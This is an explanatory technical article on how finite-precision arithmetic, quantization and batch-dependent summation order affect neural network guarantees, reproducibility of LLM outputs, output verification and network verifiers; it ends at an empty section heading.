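# Do theoretical guarantees about neural networks survive finite-precision arithmetic?

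## What does finite precision change in a neural network's arithmetic?

A neural network is a function that chains many simple numerical steps. In the simplest kind, each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of learned weights, adds a vector of learned biases, and applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The values passed between layers are called activations. Large language models also use other operations, such as softmax, which converts a list of scores into probabilities using exponentials and a division, but most of their arithmetic is still matrix multiplication.

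Theorems establish which functions a neural network of a given size can represent and when training converges. Programs called verifiers try to prove properties of one particular network, for instance that no image within a small distance of a given photograph receives a different label. Nearly all these results assume that weights and activations are real numbers and that arithmetic is exact. The computer that runs the network stores each number in a limited number of bits. It rounds after almost every operation, results can fall outside the range it can represent, and its sums depend on the order in which it adds. A guarantee for exact arithmetic therefore needs a further argument before it applies to the running program, and the outcome of that argument differs between guarantees.

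### The network on paper and the network that runs

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, write the real-arithmetic model as f(x; θ), with real-valued parameters θ, and the deployed network as r(x; θ, E). E stands for the whole environment: number format, rounding rule, order of operations, software and hardware. Changing E gives a different function even if every weight stays the same. If E does not fix the order of additions, r(x; θ, E) is a set of possible outputs, so the definition allows for variation between runs of the same model.

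Rounding occurs at nearly every stage of a layer. Storing the weights in 16 bits or fewer rounds them before any input arrives, and the processor rounds activations each time it writes them to memory in a short format. Multiplication often adds no rounding error, because the product of two bfloat16 numbers needs at most 16 significant bits and float32 holds 24. Adding the products in long sums does cause rounding, thousands of times per output. ReLU is exact, but exponentials and divisions are not, and GPU code often computes them with fast approximations that have larger errors than correctly rounded results.

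*Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) calls the list of these rounding points and their formats a precision plan. The choice of plan can affect accuracy. In Shi's example, computing one entry of the gradient of a normalization step in float64 gives 0.00146491. An implementation that takes bfloat16 inputs but works internally in float32 gives 0.00146484. The standard PyTorch version, run in bfloat16, gives 0.0018158, which is 24% above the float64 value.

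### Floating-point numbers

A floating-point number is stored in base-two scientific notation, as a sign, a significand (the digits) and an exponent (the position of the point). Its value is ± significand × 2^exponent. The float16 format uses one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the digits after the point. The digit before the point is 1 for all normal numbers, so it is not stored, and their significand has eleven bits in total.

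The numbers a format can represent are further apart at larger magnitudes. Neighbouring float16 values are 2^-10 apart between 1 and 2, and 32 apart between 32,768 and 65,504. An exact result that falls between two neighbouring values must be rounded. Under the usual rule, round-to-nearest, it is rounded to the closer one, or, if it is exactly halfway, to the one whose last significand bit is 0. In float16, for example, the integer 2049 is halfway between 2048 and 2050 and is rounded to 2048. The unit roundoff, u, is the largest relative error that one rounding can cause, and equals 2^-p for a format with p significand bits.

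That relative limit does not hold at either end of the range. The largest finite float16 value is 65,504, and an exact result of 65,520 or more overflows to infinity. The smallest positive normal float16 value is 2^-14. The subnormal numbers below it have a leading digit of 0 and a fixed spacing of 2^-24, so they carry fewer significant bits as they shrink. Results that are smaller still underflow to zero. Some systems set subnormal results to zero too.

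The significand sizes and ranges below come from Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*.

| Format | Significand bits | Unit roundoff u | Largest value | Main use with neural networks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 53 | 2^-53 ≈ 1.1 × 10^-16 | 1.8 × 10^308 | reference results |
| float32 | 24 | 2^-24 ≈ 6.0 × 10^-8 | 3.4 × 10^38 | long sums; the main copy of the weights in training |
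| float16 | 11 | 2^-11 ≈ 0.0005 | 65,504 | weights and activations |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 2^-8 ≈ 0.004 | 3.4 × 10^38 | weights and activations, in training and serving |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 2^-4 ≈ 0.06 | 448 | inputs to matrix multiplication, in training and serving |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 2^-2 = 0.25 | 6 | weights and some activations, with shared scales |

The labels E4M3 and E2M1 give the number of exponent bits and stored significand bits. Float16 and bfloat16 are the same size, but bfloat16 keeps the range of float32 and has three fewer bits of precision than float16. FP4 has only eight magnitudes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6), which is too coarse to use alone, so a block of neighbouring numbers shares a scale factor. In MXFP4, 32 numbers share a power-of-two scale. In NVFP4, 16 numbers share an FP8 scale, and a further float32 scale covers the whole matrix. The older formats in the table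 follow IEEE 754 or stay close to it. *Novel Aspects of IEEE SA P3109 Arithmetic Formats for Machine Learning* (Fitzgibbon, Wintersteiger and Sarnoff, 2026) describes the corresponding standard for very short machine-learning formats, IEEE P3109, which was still a draft at the time.

Large models mix these formats. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, NVIDIA (2025) described 8-bit training as widely adopted. It trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens with most matrix multiplications in 4 bits. Softmax, normalization and the last few blocks of layers stayed in bfloat16 or float32, and the optimizer, which updates the weights, kept its main copy of them in float32. Training diverged when every linear layer ran in 4 bits. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) used the same recipe on a much larger model, with 15% of the network in higher precision, and its training loss stayed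 within 0.4% of the bfloat16 loss on average. Keeping a float32 main copy is also common elsewhere. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), for instance, every 8-bit version of a weight is a temporary copy of a float32 original.

Models are routinely served with 4-bit weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) rounds most of its weights to MXFP4 during the later stages of training, so that the model adapts to the loss of precision, and then runs on the 4-bit weights directly. The model card of *Kimi K3* lists MXFP4 weights with 8-bit activations. The Qwen family comes in bfloat16, FP8 and 4-bit integer versions, and *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) ran all three on a single GPU.

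Average scores change little at lower precision. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) reports that 4-bit weights lower scores by about one point on the knowledge test MMLU and by up to four on the arithmetic test GSM8K. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the bfloat16 and NVFP4 versions of one model both score 52.20% on a software-repair benchmark and differ by 2.4 points on a benchmark of command-line tasks. But two versions with the same average score can still answer many individual inputs differently, and a guarantee usually concerns individual inputs.

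### The error in a long sum

Numerical analysts reason about rounding with what they call the standard model. For an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two floating-point numbers a and b, the computed result is

fl(a op b) = (a op b)(1 + d), with |d| ≤ u,

so long as it neither overflows nor lands among the subnormals. To cover the subnormals, Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, adds to each product an absolute error of at most half the smallest positive subnormal. The model fixes no value for d, which depends on a and b. It only limits the size.

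In a sum these factors compound. Adding three numbers from left to right gives ((x₁ + x₂)(1 + d₁) + x₃)(1 + d₂): the first two terms pick up two error factors and the last picks up one. *TAO* (2025) carries the same expansion through for n terms, using the fact that a product of m such factors differs from 1 by at most mu/(1 − mu), provided mu is below 1. A dot product, the operation behind every entry of a matrix multiplication, has one more rounding per term for the product itself. For vectors x and y of length n this leads to the classical bound:

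|computed − exact| ≤ nu/(1 − nu) × (|x₁y₁| + … + |xₙyₙ|).

The bound holds for every summation order, which is useful because the order is often unknown. But it is relative to the sum of the products' absolute values. If large positive and negative products nearly cancel, that sum is far larger than the answer, and an error that is tiny relative to the sum can exceed the answer.

Dot products of length n = 4096 are ordinary in language models. With float32 accumulation, nu is 2^12 × 2^-24 = 2^-12, or about 0.00024, so the error in the computed dot product is at most about 0.024% of the sum of absolute products. With bfloat16 accumulation, nu is 2^12 × 2^-8 = 16, which violates the condition nu < 1, and the formula gives a meaningless negative number. Murray avoids the condition by keeping the factor in its original form, (1 + u)^n − 1, which is valid for every n. For bfloat16 that factor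 is about 8.6 million, so the bound holds but is too large to be useful.

The worst-case bound is often too pessimistic, because rounding errors tend to differ in sign and partly cancel. Higham and Mary (2019) proved in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis* that if the errors behave like independent random variables with mean zero, the factor in the bound grows with the square root of n instead of n. For 4096 terms in float32, with a 1% chance that the bound fails, their formula gives a factor of about 0.00002, roughly a twelfth of the worst case. In bfloat16 it gives about 2.9, which allows an error nearly three times the sum of absolute products, so even this more optimistic analysis provides no useful guarantee at that precision.

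The randomness assumption can fail. Shi names tensors of identical values as one case, because their errors repeat. For example, suppose a computer adds 4096 ones from left to right in bfloat16. The running total reaches 256 without error. The next bfloat16 number is 258, so 256 + 1 is a tie and rounds back to 256. Every later addition rounds the same way, so the final result is 256 instead of 4096.

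### The order of a sum

Adding the same 4096 ones in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, gives exactly 4096 in bfloat16, since every partial sum is a power of two. Both orders would give the same sum in real arithmetic. Their bfloat16 results differ because floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can be different numbers.

A three-term example from Szász and colleagues shows that the result of a sum can depend on both the number format and the order of the terms. Evaluated from left to right in float32, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0, because float32 numbers just above 2^24 are two apart and 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24. Float64 can represent 2^24 + 1 exactly, so the same calculation gives 1. Reordering the terms as 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 also gives 1 in float32, because the large numbers cancel before the 1 is added.

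The fast matrix units in graphics processors, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores, complicate this further because they do not follow IEEE 754. Khattak and Mikaitis explain that normalizing and rounding after every addition would require too much circuitry, so these units align a group of products, add them together and round once. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out the details in *Hawkeye* by feeding the hardware specially chosen numbers. For float16 inputs, NVIDIA's Ampere chips add eight products and the running total together, then the next eight. Hopper chips add sixteen products at once. Both chop off the excess bits instead of rounding to nearest, which roughly doubles the maximum error of each step.

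Finite precision can visibly change the result of a dot product with only four terms. Badash and colleagues take the dot product of (65504, 1, −65504, 1) and (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001), where the exact answer is about 0.002. NVIDIA's A100 GPU returns 0.0020, while its L40S GPU returns 0.

Hardware described as using "float32 accumulation" may therefore add with less than float32 precision. According to *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026), the FP8 units on Hopper and the related Ada chips keep only about 13 fractional bits while they add. If the effective unit roundoff were 2^-13, nu for 4096 terms would be 0.5 instead of 0.00024.

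### From one layer to many

Each layer of a network receives the error from the layer before it, stretches or shrinks that error roughly as it would any other change in its input, and adds rounding error of its own. Murray writes this as a recurrence, D_k = α_k × D_(k−1) + β_k, where D_k bounds the deviation after layer k, α_k is the most the layer can amplify an incoming error, and β_k accounts for the layer's own rounding. If the α's exceed 1, the bound grows exponentially with depth, and *LAMP* (2026) reports that worst-case rounding bounds for deep networks generally grow this way.

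Such growth can occur in an actual network as well as in a bound. *Limitations of neural network training due to numerical instability of backpropagation* (Karner, Kazeev and Petersen, 2022) constructs a network with 8 layers of 65 neurons and weights no larger than 10. In 16-digit decimal arithmetic, which is about as accurate as float64, its error was as large as the correct output. The error arises because the network ends by subtracting two huge, nearly equal numbers. Trained networks do not normally look like this, and Murray found very small deviations in ordinary image classifiers at float32. However, the real-arithmetic model does not distinguish networks with small rounding errors from those with large ones.

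### Quantization

Storing a number in a short format is itself a rounding step, and when the grid is very small it goes by the name of quantization. The basic recipe picks a scale s and replaces each weight w by

w′ = s × round(w/s).

For each weight w, the computer stores a small integer code, round(w/s), and it stores s once for a whole group of weights. With 4-bit integers, the codes might run from −7 to 7, and a common choice of s maps the largest weight in the group to 7. The two sets of four weights below both have a largest weight of 0.70, so s = 0.1 for each.

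| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | −0.31 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Model B | 0.70 | −0.27 | 0.14 | −0.03 |
| Code, for A and for B | 7 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Quantized weight, for A and for B | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

Quantization turns models A and B into the same model. Before quantization they give different outputs on some inputs, such as (0, 0, 0, 1), where A outputs 0.04 and B outputs −0.03. A classifier based on the sign of the output would put these in different classes. After quantization both models output 0. With s fixed at 0.1, any second weight between −0.35 and −0.25 receives the code −3, and about fifty different bfloat16 numbers lie in that interval. The same holds for every weight, so an enormous number of full-precision models map to each quantized model. (Full precision here means the unquantized version, usually in 16 or 32 bits, not exact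 real numbers.) Quantization can also move nearly equal weights further apart. Weights of −0.349 and −0.351 fall on either side of a rounding boundary, so they become −0.3 and −0.4, a full step apart.

Unlike floating-point rounding, rounding to an evenly spaced grid has the same error bound for every weight: each moves by at most s/2, here 0.05. That is small relative to the weight 0.70, but the weight 0.04 rounds to zero. An FP4 grid spaces its values unevenly and preserves small weights better. If the weights are scaled so that 0.70 maps to 6, model A becomes roughly (0.70, −0.35, 0.12, 0.06), and the fourth weight stays nonzero.

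Quantization changes the weights once, before the model runs, and the arithmetic on the new weights then rounds as usual. A quantized model therefore has its own real-arithmetic model, which is the function its rounded weights would compute exactly. For a guarantee about the original network to carry over to the quantized model as it runs, it must account for both the change in the weights and the rounding in the arithmetic. *DeepSeek-V4* converts its 4-bit weights to 8 bits for computation without loss, but the error from quantizing the original weights remains, and the sums still round.

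### Four things that can happen to a guarantee

Some guarantees hold unchanged, most simply when the arithmetic never rounds. If weights and activations are 8-bit integers between −127 and 127, a sum of 4096 products has magnitude at most about 66 million, which fits in a 32-bit integer. The machine then computes the exact sum in any order of addition, so theorems about the exact sum apply to the machine's sum too. A statement about real numbers may need rewording before it can hold in finite precision, and occasionally the reworded version is stronger. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* that floating-point networks can exactly match the rounded version of any target function, whereas the classical theorem guarantees only a close approximation to continuous functions.

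Other guarantees hold once an error term is added, as with Murray's certificates for image classifiers. In real arithmetic, an answer is safe if its lead over the runner-up is larger than any change in that lead within the permitted distance of the input. For the deployed network, the lead must be large enough to cover a proved bound on the rounding error as well. Some inputs no longer pass, but for those that do, the guarantee covers the machine's actual outputs.

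A guarantee can also hold only for a fixed execution. In float32, 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 evaluates to 1 from left to right, but 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 evaluates to 0. A claim about the sum therefore has to specify the order of operations. For a large model, it also has to specify the number format, software version and chip. Specifying all this is demanding, but it can make results reproducible. Badash and colleagues reproduced GPU matrix products bit for bit on an ordinary processor in all 100,000 random trials, once they knew which GPU had done the work.

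Finally, a guarantee can fail: the statement is true in real arithmetic, but the deployed network violates it. Szász and colleagues built networks that fail this way, with behaviour that appears only in a particular deployment environment. Failure does not require an adversary, and it can also depend on the number format and the order of operations. For example, adding 4096 ones in float32 gives a total of at least 4000 in any order, but adding them from left to right in bfloat16 gives a total far below 4000.

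## Does a deployed model compute the same function every time?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The serving software can then draw the next token at random from those probabilities or always take the most probable one. The second method, greedy decoding, involves no chance, so a model with fixed weights should continue a given prompt the same way every time.

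In practice, a deployed model often does not compute the same function every time. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

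### Why the order of addition changes

As Thinking Machines Lab points out, the computation from prompt to logits normally contains no atomic adds, the GPU instructions that let cores add their results to a shared total as they finish. When the lab multiplied the same two bfloat16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit. Some GPU programs do use atomic adds, and their order of addition can change between runs because the cores finish in an unpredictable order. This is also a common explanation for why a model's outputs vary. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute the changing order to the scheduling of parallel threads.

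The main cause is that the batch size changes. A server stacks requests from many users into one matrix and processes them together to make better use of the GPU. For each operation, the software picks a kernel (a GPU program for that operation), and the fastest kernel depends on how many rows the matrix has. With many rows, each core can compute whole dot products. With few rows, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each dot product into pieces, sum the pieces on different cores and then add the partial sums. This groups the same terms differently, as does splitting a layer across more GPUs.

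Changing the batch size can have a large effect when terms cancel. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row by a matrix in float32, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. The absolute values of the products summed for each entry total about 2 billion, but the products nearly cancel, so no entry is larger than about 1.7 million.

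So a user's output can depend on how busy the server is. In the notation r(x; θ, E), the environment E includes the number of other requests in the batch. It does not seem to include their content, since changing the content of neighbouring requests never affected the result in the experiments in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026).

### From a rounding error to a different answer

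Yuan and colleagues show where two bfloat16 runs of the same model first choose different tokens. In one run, the most probable next token was "know", at 49.75%, ahead of "have" at 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The ratio of two softmax probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits, so the logits in the first run were 0.125 apart. Adjacent bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are also 0.125 apart. A shift of one rounding step was therefore enough to remove the lead of "know", and greedy decoding chose "have".

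After that, even the real-arithmetic model, which does no rounding, would continue the two texts differently. The network computes each new token from all the text so far, and the two texts now contain different words.

Yuan and colleagues measured the size of this effect. They ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics and programming problems, using greedy decoding throughout. They tested each model in 12 configurations, one for each combination of GPU type (two types), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table gives their results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long chains of reasoning. "Spread" means the standard deviation across the 12 configurations.

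| | bfloat16 | float16 | float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AIME'24 (30 competition problems)** | | | |
| Spread in accuracy, percentage points | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| Spread in answer length, tokens | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| Problems on which outputs diverged | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Average position of the first difference | token 46 | token 430 | none |
| **MATH500 (500 problems)** | | | |
| Spread in accuracy, percentage points | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
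| Spread in answer length, tokens | 2,774 | 2,090 | 139 |
| Problems on which outputs diverged | 99.6% | 86.0% | 5.8% |
| Average position of the first difference | token 65 | token 395 | token 1,826 |

AIME has only 30 problems, so one answer changes the score by 3.3 points, which helps explain why that spread is so large. The two models without long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on AIME in bfloat16. Their answers were much shorter, which leaves fewer chances for the top two tokens to swap. Reasoning models also have more steps at which those two tokens have nearly equal probability.

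Float32 reduces divergence but does not eliminate it. On the hardest programming problems, 24% of the reasoning model's outputs still diverged. Float32 also roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with bfloat16. Yuan and colleagues' compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in bfloat16 and converts them to float32 just before each multiplication. It used 34% less memory than full float32, and fewer than 3.4% of outputs diverged in their test.

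### Changing only the number format

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares bfloat16 with float16 on the same GPU at the same batch size. Repeated runs within each format were bit-identical, so any difference between the two came from the format alone. Depending on the model and benchmark, the two formats produced different texts for 49% to 100% of prompts.

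They also give the exact condition for a swap. Suppose token a leads token b, with logits z_a and z_b, and changing the format shifts these logits by d_a and d_b. Then b overtakes a exactly when

d_b − d_a > z_a − z_b.

An error that shifts the top two tokens' logits equally doesn't change which token is chosen, and even a large error may not change it if the top token's lead is larger. When the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama was given 100 arithmetic prompts, the outputs diverged on 59. The error just before the output layer was about the same in these as in the other 41, but the top token's lead averaged 0.04 at the point of divergence, compared with 5.7 at matching points in the prompts that agreed. In 30 of the 59 cases, the top two tokens were exactly tied in bfloat16.

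One fix is therefore to recompute the final matrix multiplication, which produces the logits, in float32 when the lead falls below 0.001. The lead fell below this threshold at about 1% of steps, and the recomputation added less than 4% to the running time. Agreement on the TinyLlama prompts rose from 41% to 63%, compared with 88% when all the arithmetic was done in float32. The remaining disagreement comes from the stored weights, which bfloat16 and float16 round differently before any arithmetic begins.

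The gain of 22 to 36 percentage points that Du and colleagues give in their summary comes from the models on which the repair worked best. The gain was 8 to 10 points on Mistral-7B and OLMoE, 3 on Qwen2.5-3B, and zero on two other Qwen models whose outputs diverged on every prompt. The repair added only one point when every linear layer ran in FP8, because the two runs already differed too much before they reached the output layer. It also stopped helping at batch sizes of 8 or more. Du and colleagues attribute this to larger batches changing the summation order, so the recomputed steps can make the text diverge again instead of bringing the two runs together. The full comparison covers models up to 7 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence of how often much larger models diverge.

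### Making the sums independent of the batch

A batch-invariant kernel adds the terms of each request in the same order regardless of what else is in the batch. For matrix multiplication, the simplest approach is to use the same kernel configuration for every batch size, which sacrifices some speed. Attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens, is harder because its sums grow with the text. An ordinary kernel might split a sum over 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250, with the number of pieces depending on the load. Thinking Machines Lab instead fixes the size of each piece. With pieces of 256 tokens, the same sum is always split into three full pieces and one of 232.

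With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 Feynman completions were identical, but serving was slower. A test workload of 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard version of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions.

Both vLLM and its main open-source rival, SGLang, now offer a deterministic mode based on this approach, which SGLang's developers credit to Thinking Machines Lab in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). These modes can still slow down generation. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured 1.6 to 6.3 times the normal time per output token in SGLang, and 2.8 to 10.3 times in vLLM. A request that needs determinism can also slow down other users' requests. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), throughput fell by 56% when one of eleven requests required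 determinism, because the whole batch had to go through the slower kernels.

More recent methods slow the server much less. Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results change mainly because the software switches between kernels as the batch changes. Their system fixes the values that determine which kernel is used, and takes 4% to 17% longer per token than normal. *CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* (2026) instead keep the shape of the batch constant, for instance by padding it, so that the ordinary kernels add in the same order each time. *BlockLock* adds 5% to 7% to vLLM's running time in batches of four. So in late 2026 a server can be deterministic with little slowdown, though most of the systems that achieve this are research systems. Reinforcement learning motivates much of this work, because training suffers when the training and serving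 software compute different probabilities for the same model.

### Repeatable, identical and correct

Batch-invariant kernels make a model's results repeatable on one machine, but they don't guarantee identical results on different machines. Even if the results are identical across machines, they may differ from those of the real-arithmetic model.

In Cankaya's measurements, different physical cards of the same GPU model gave bit-identical outputs, even when rented from different cloud providers. Outputs differed between GPU models because their tensor cores add different numbers of products at a time and their circuits approximate functions such as the exponential differently. Major updates to the kernel libraries also changed the network's internal activations by 1% to 5%. The environment-dependent networks of Szász and colleagues exploit differences of this kind.

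A repeatable result can still be wrong. Summing 4096 ones from left to right in bfloat16 gives 256 on every run and on every machine that follows the standard, which is too small by a factor of 16. Agreement between runs with *different* summation orders is better evidence of correctness, since rounding errors that mattered would probably have made the results disagree, but it is still not proof. A proof about the deployed network must either fix the summation order or cover every order that the server might use.

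### A production failure

In August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to receive worse answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the problem to three bugs, one of which involved mixed precision. The models computed token probabilities in bfloat16, but the processors in Google's TPU chips work natively in float32, so the compiler converted some operations to float32 to save time. Operations that should have agreed on the most probable token then sometimes disagreed, and that token could drop out of consideration.

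In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a precision problem that caused dropped tokens. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. Removing it exposed a second, worse fault in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong tokens, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

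The fault was hard to find because the same prompt could succeed in one request and fail in the next, and the behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools. Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not detect the degradation users were reporting. The company eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one and moved more operations to float32. A bound on the rounding error in the probabilities would not have prevented the fault, because the sampling code relied on two operations ranking the same token first, and even a tiny error can make their results differ.

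### What this does to benchmark comparisons

Researchers often compare models using one greedy run each, assuming a second run would give the same score. Suppose two equally good models both had the bfloat16 spread in the table above, and their errors were independent. The difference between their scores would then have a standard deviation of about 13 points on AIME and 1.5 points on MATH500. A one-point lead on MATH500 could easily come from the choice of GPU.

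Individual answers can also change while average accuracy stays nearly the same. Du and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B 100 arithmetic problems in each format, and its accuracy was 27% in bfloat16 and 28% in float16. But it solved 19 of the problems in only one format, 9 in bfloat16 and 10 in float16. Llama-3.2-3B, a stronger model, had only 2 such problems. Different text can still produce the same result. On a set of programming problems, Qwen2.5-3B wrote the same text in both formats only 26% of the time, but its programs had the same pass or fail result on 98% of problems. In a larger test, Xin and colleagues changed only the load on an SGLang server, and the model's answer changed on 33 of 1,319 arithmetic problems.

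Yuan and colleagues recommend drawing tokens at random, averaging many runs and reporting error bars, or using float32 if there is time for only one greedy run. For the reasoning model in the table, averaging more runs cut the bfloat16 spread on AIME from 1.7 points with 16 random runs per problem to 0.4 with 64. Float32 was no better with 64 runs; its spread was 0.7 points.

### Re-running a model as a check

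Re-running a model is also a way to check where an output came from. A customer could use it to find out whether a provider has quietly substituted a cheaper, quantized model, and an inspector enforcing an international agreement on AI could use it to find out whether a data centre did the computation it reported. But if the same model can give different text when re-run, a mismatch doesn't prove that the provider or data centre cheated. An auditor who used float16 to check a log produced in bfloat16 would reject a large share of genuine outputs.

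One response is to use checks that tolerate the noise. *TOPLOC* (2025) has the provider store a fingerprint of the model's activations that is less than a thousandth of their full size and still matches after small numerical changes. *DiFR* (2025) compares tokens. The provider and the checker use the same random seed, so a trusted copy of the model can predict nearly every token, and too many wrong predictions suggest that something else produced the text. With 300 tokens, this method distinguished a 4-bit version of a model from the original with an AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

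These methods should work well against a provider who is cutting costs, but less well against an operator who deliberately stays within the tolerance. Cankaya notes that such an operator could hide messages in the choice between acceptable tokens, or slightly modify the software to run unreported work.

Cankaya therefore argues for exact matching. With vLLM's default settings, repeated runs were bit-identical when the GPU model, software versions, number format, number of GPUs sharing each layer and batch size were fixed. The exceptions were some integer-quantized models whose kernels used atomic adds. Only the batch size normally changes while a server is running, so the operator would need to log one extra number for each pass through the network. Any mismatch would then count as a failure, and the rounding errors would be evidence of which hardware and software had produced the output.

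The checker does not need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces the results of four NVIDIA GPU models bit for bit. Badash and colleagues emulated matrix products, and Cankaya's emulator also covers attention and the hardware's approximate functions. Most of the tests ran single blocks of a 4-billion-parameter model, and one ran a complete pass through all 36 blocks. To check much larger models, the checker would have to reproduce every kernel they use and update the emulator whenever the software changed.

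With a cryptographic proof, the checker doesn't need to re-run the computation. The provider proves that it carried out a specified computation, and the checker verifies the proof. That computation must still be a single, exactly defined function. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the function is a model with fixed quantized weights, fixed activation scales and greedy decoding, and the record of what was run must also specify the software version. The proof covers only this function. *Seal, Then Sample* uses experiments to assess how closely the quantized function matches a float32 version of the model.

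## Can a verified network fail when it runs?

Unlike testing, a verifier's proof covers every input in a given set, including inputs that nobody has tried. The deployed network can still violate a correctly proved property, because the proof usually assumes exact real arithmetic, whereas the deployed network rounds its results. Some verifiers have also "proved" properties that are false even in exact arithmetic.

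The most studied property is robustness around a single input. Suppose a network gives the image x₀ the label t. Choose a radius ε and consider all images whose pixels each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. For an image x in this set, the margin is

L(x) = score of class t − highest score of any other class.

The network is robust at x₀ if L(x) is positive throughout the set. Verifiers can also check other properties. For example, the ACAS Xu benchmark contains 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, and its properties restrict that advice over whole ranges of flight conditions.

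A verifier is sound if every property it proves is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds an input that violates it. Incomplete verifiers are usually faster but sometimes return "unknown".

### How verifiers work

One approach is to write the whole network as a set of constraints and have a solver look for an input in the set with L(x) ≤ 0. If there is no such input, the network is robust. The hard part is ReLU, y = max(0, z), because it has two cases. Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) treat the cases as alternatives in a logical formula. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the inequalities

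y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

force y = 0 when a = 0 and y = z when a = 1. Each neuron whose input could have either sign can double the number of cases. MIPVerify, a complete verifier of this type, therefore starts by looking for neurons whose input never changes sign.

Interval bound propagation takes much less computation. It replaces each number in the network with an interval and carries the intervals forward layer by layer. Suppose an input x lies between 4 and 6, two neurons compute h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 5), and the margin is L = h₁ − h₂ − 3.5. Then h₁ lies in [4, 6], and h₂ lies in [0, 1] because x − 5 lies in [−1, 1]. The lower bound on the margin is 4 − 1 − 3.5 = −0.5, which is negative and so doesn't prove robustness. The bound is too low because the intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same x. It combines h₁ = 4, which requires x = 4, with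 h₂ = 1, which requires x = 6. The true minimum is 0.5, at x = 4.

Linear bounds keep that information. For x between 4 and 6, h₁ equals x, and h₂ is never above the line 0.5(x − 4), which joins its values at the two ends. So L is at least x − 0.5(x − 4) − 3.5 = 0.5x − 1.5. This is at least 0.5 on the range, so the network is robust.

For harder problems, a verifier can use branch-and-bound, which splits the set into parts and bounds each part separately. If we split the example at x = 5, even plain intervals give a margin of at least 0.5 on both halves. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on GPUs. It won VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, in 2025 and again in 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reports the 2025 win.

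### Two ways for a certificate to be false

A verifier is itself a program that uses floating-point numbers, so its rounding can lead it to accept a property that is false for the real-arithmetic model. This error is in the verifier's calculation, and more precise arithmetic there can fix it.

A verifier's result can also be correct for the real-arithmetic model but false for the deployed network. Making the verifier more precise does not fix this. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) called the pursuit of precision the wrong direction because deployed networks themselves use floating-point numbers.

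### Verifiers misled by rounding

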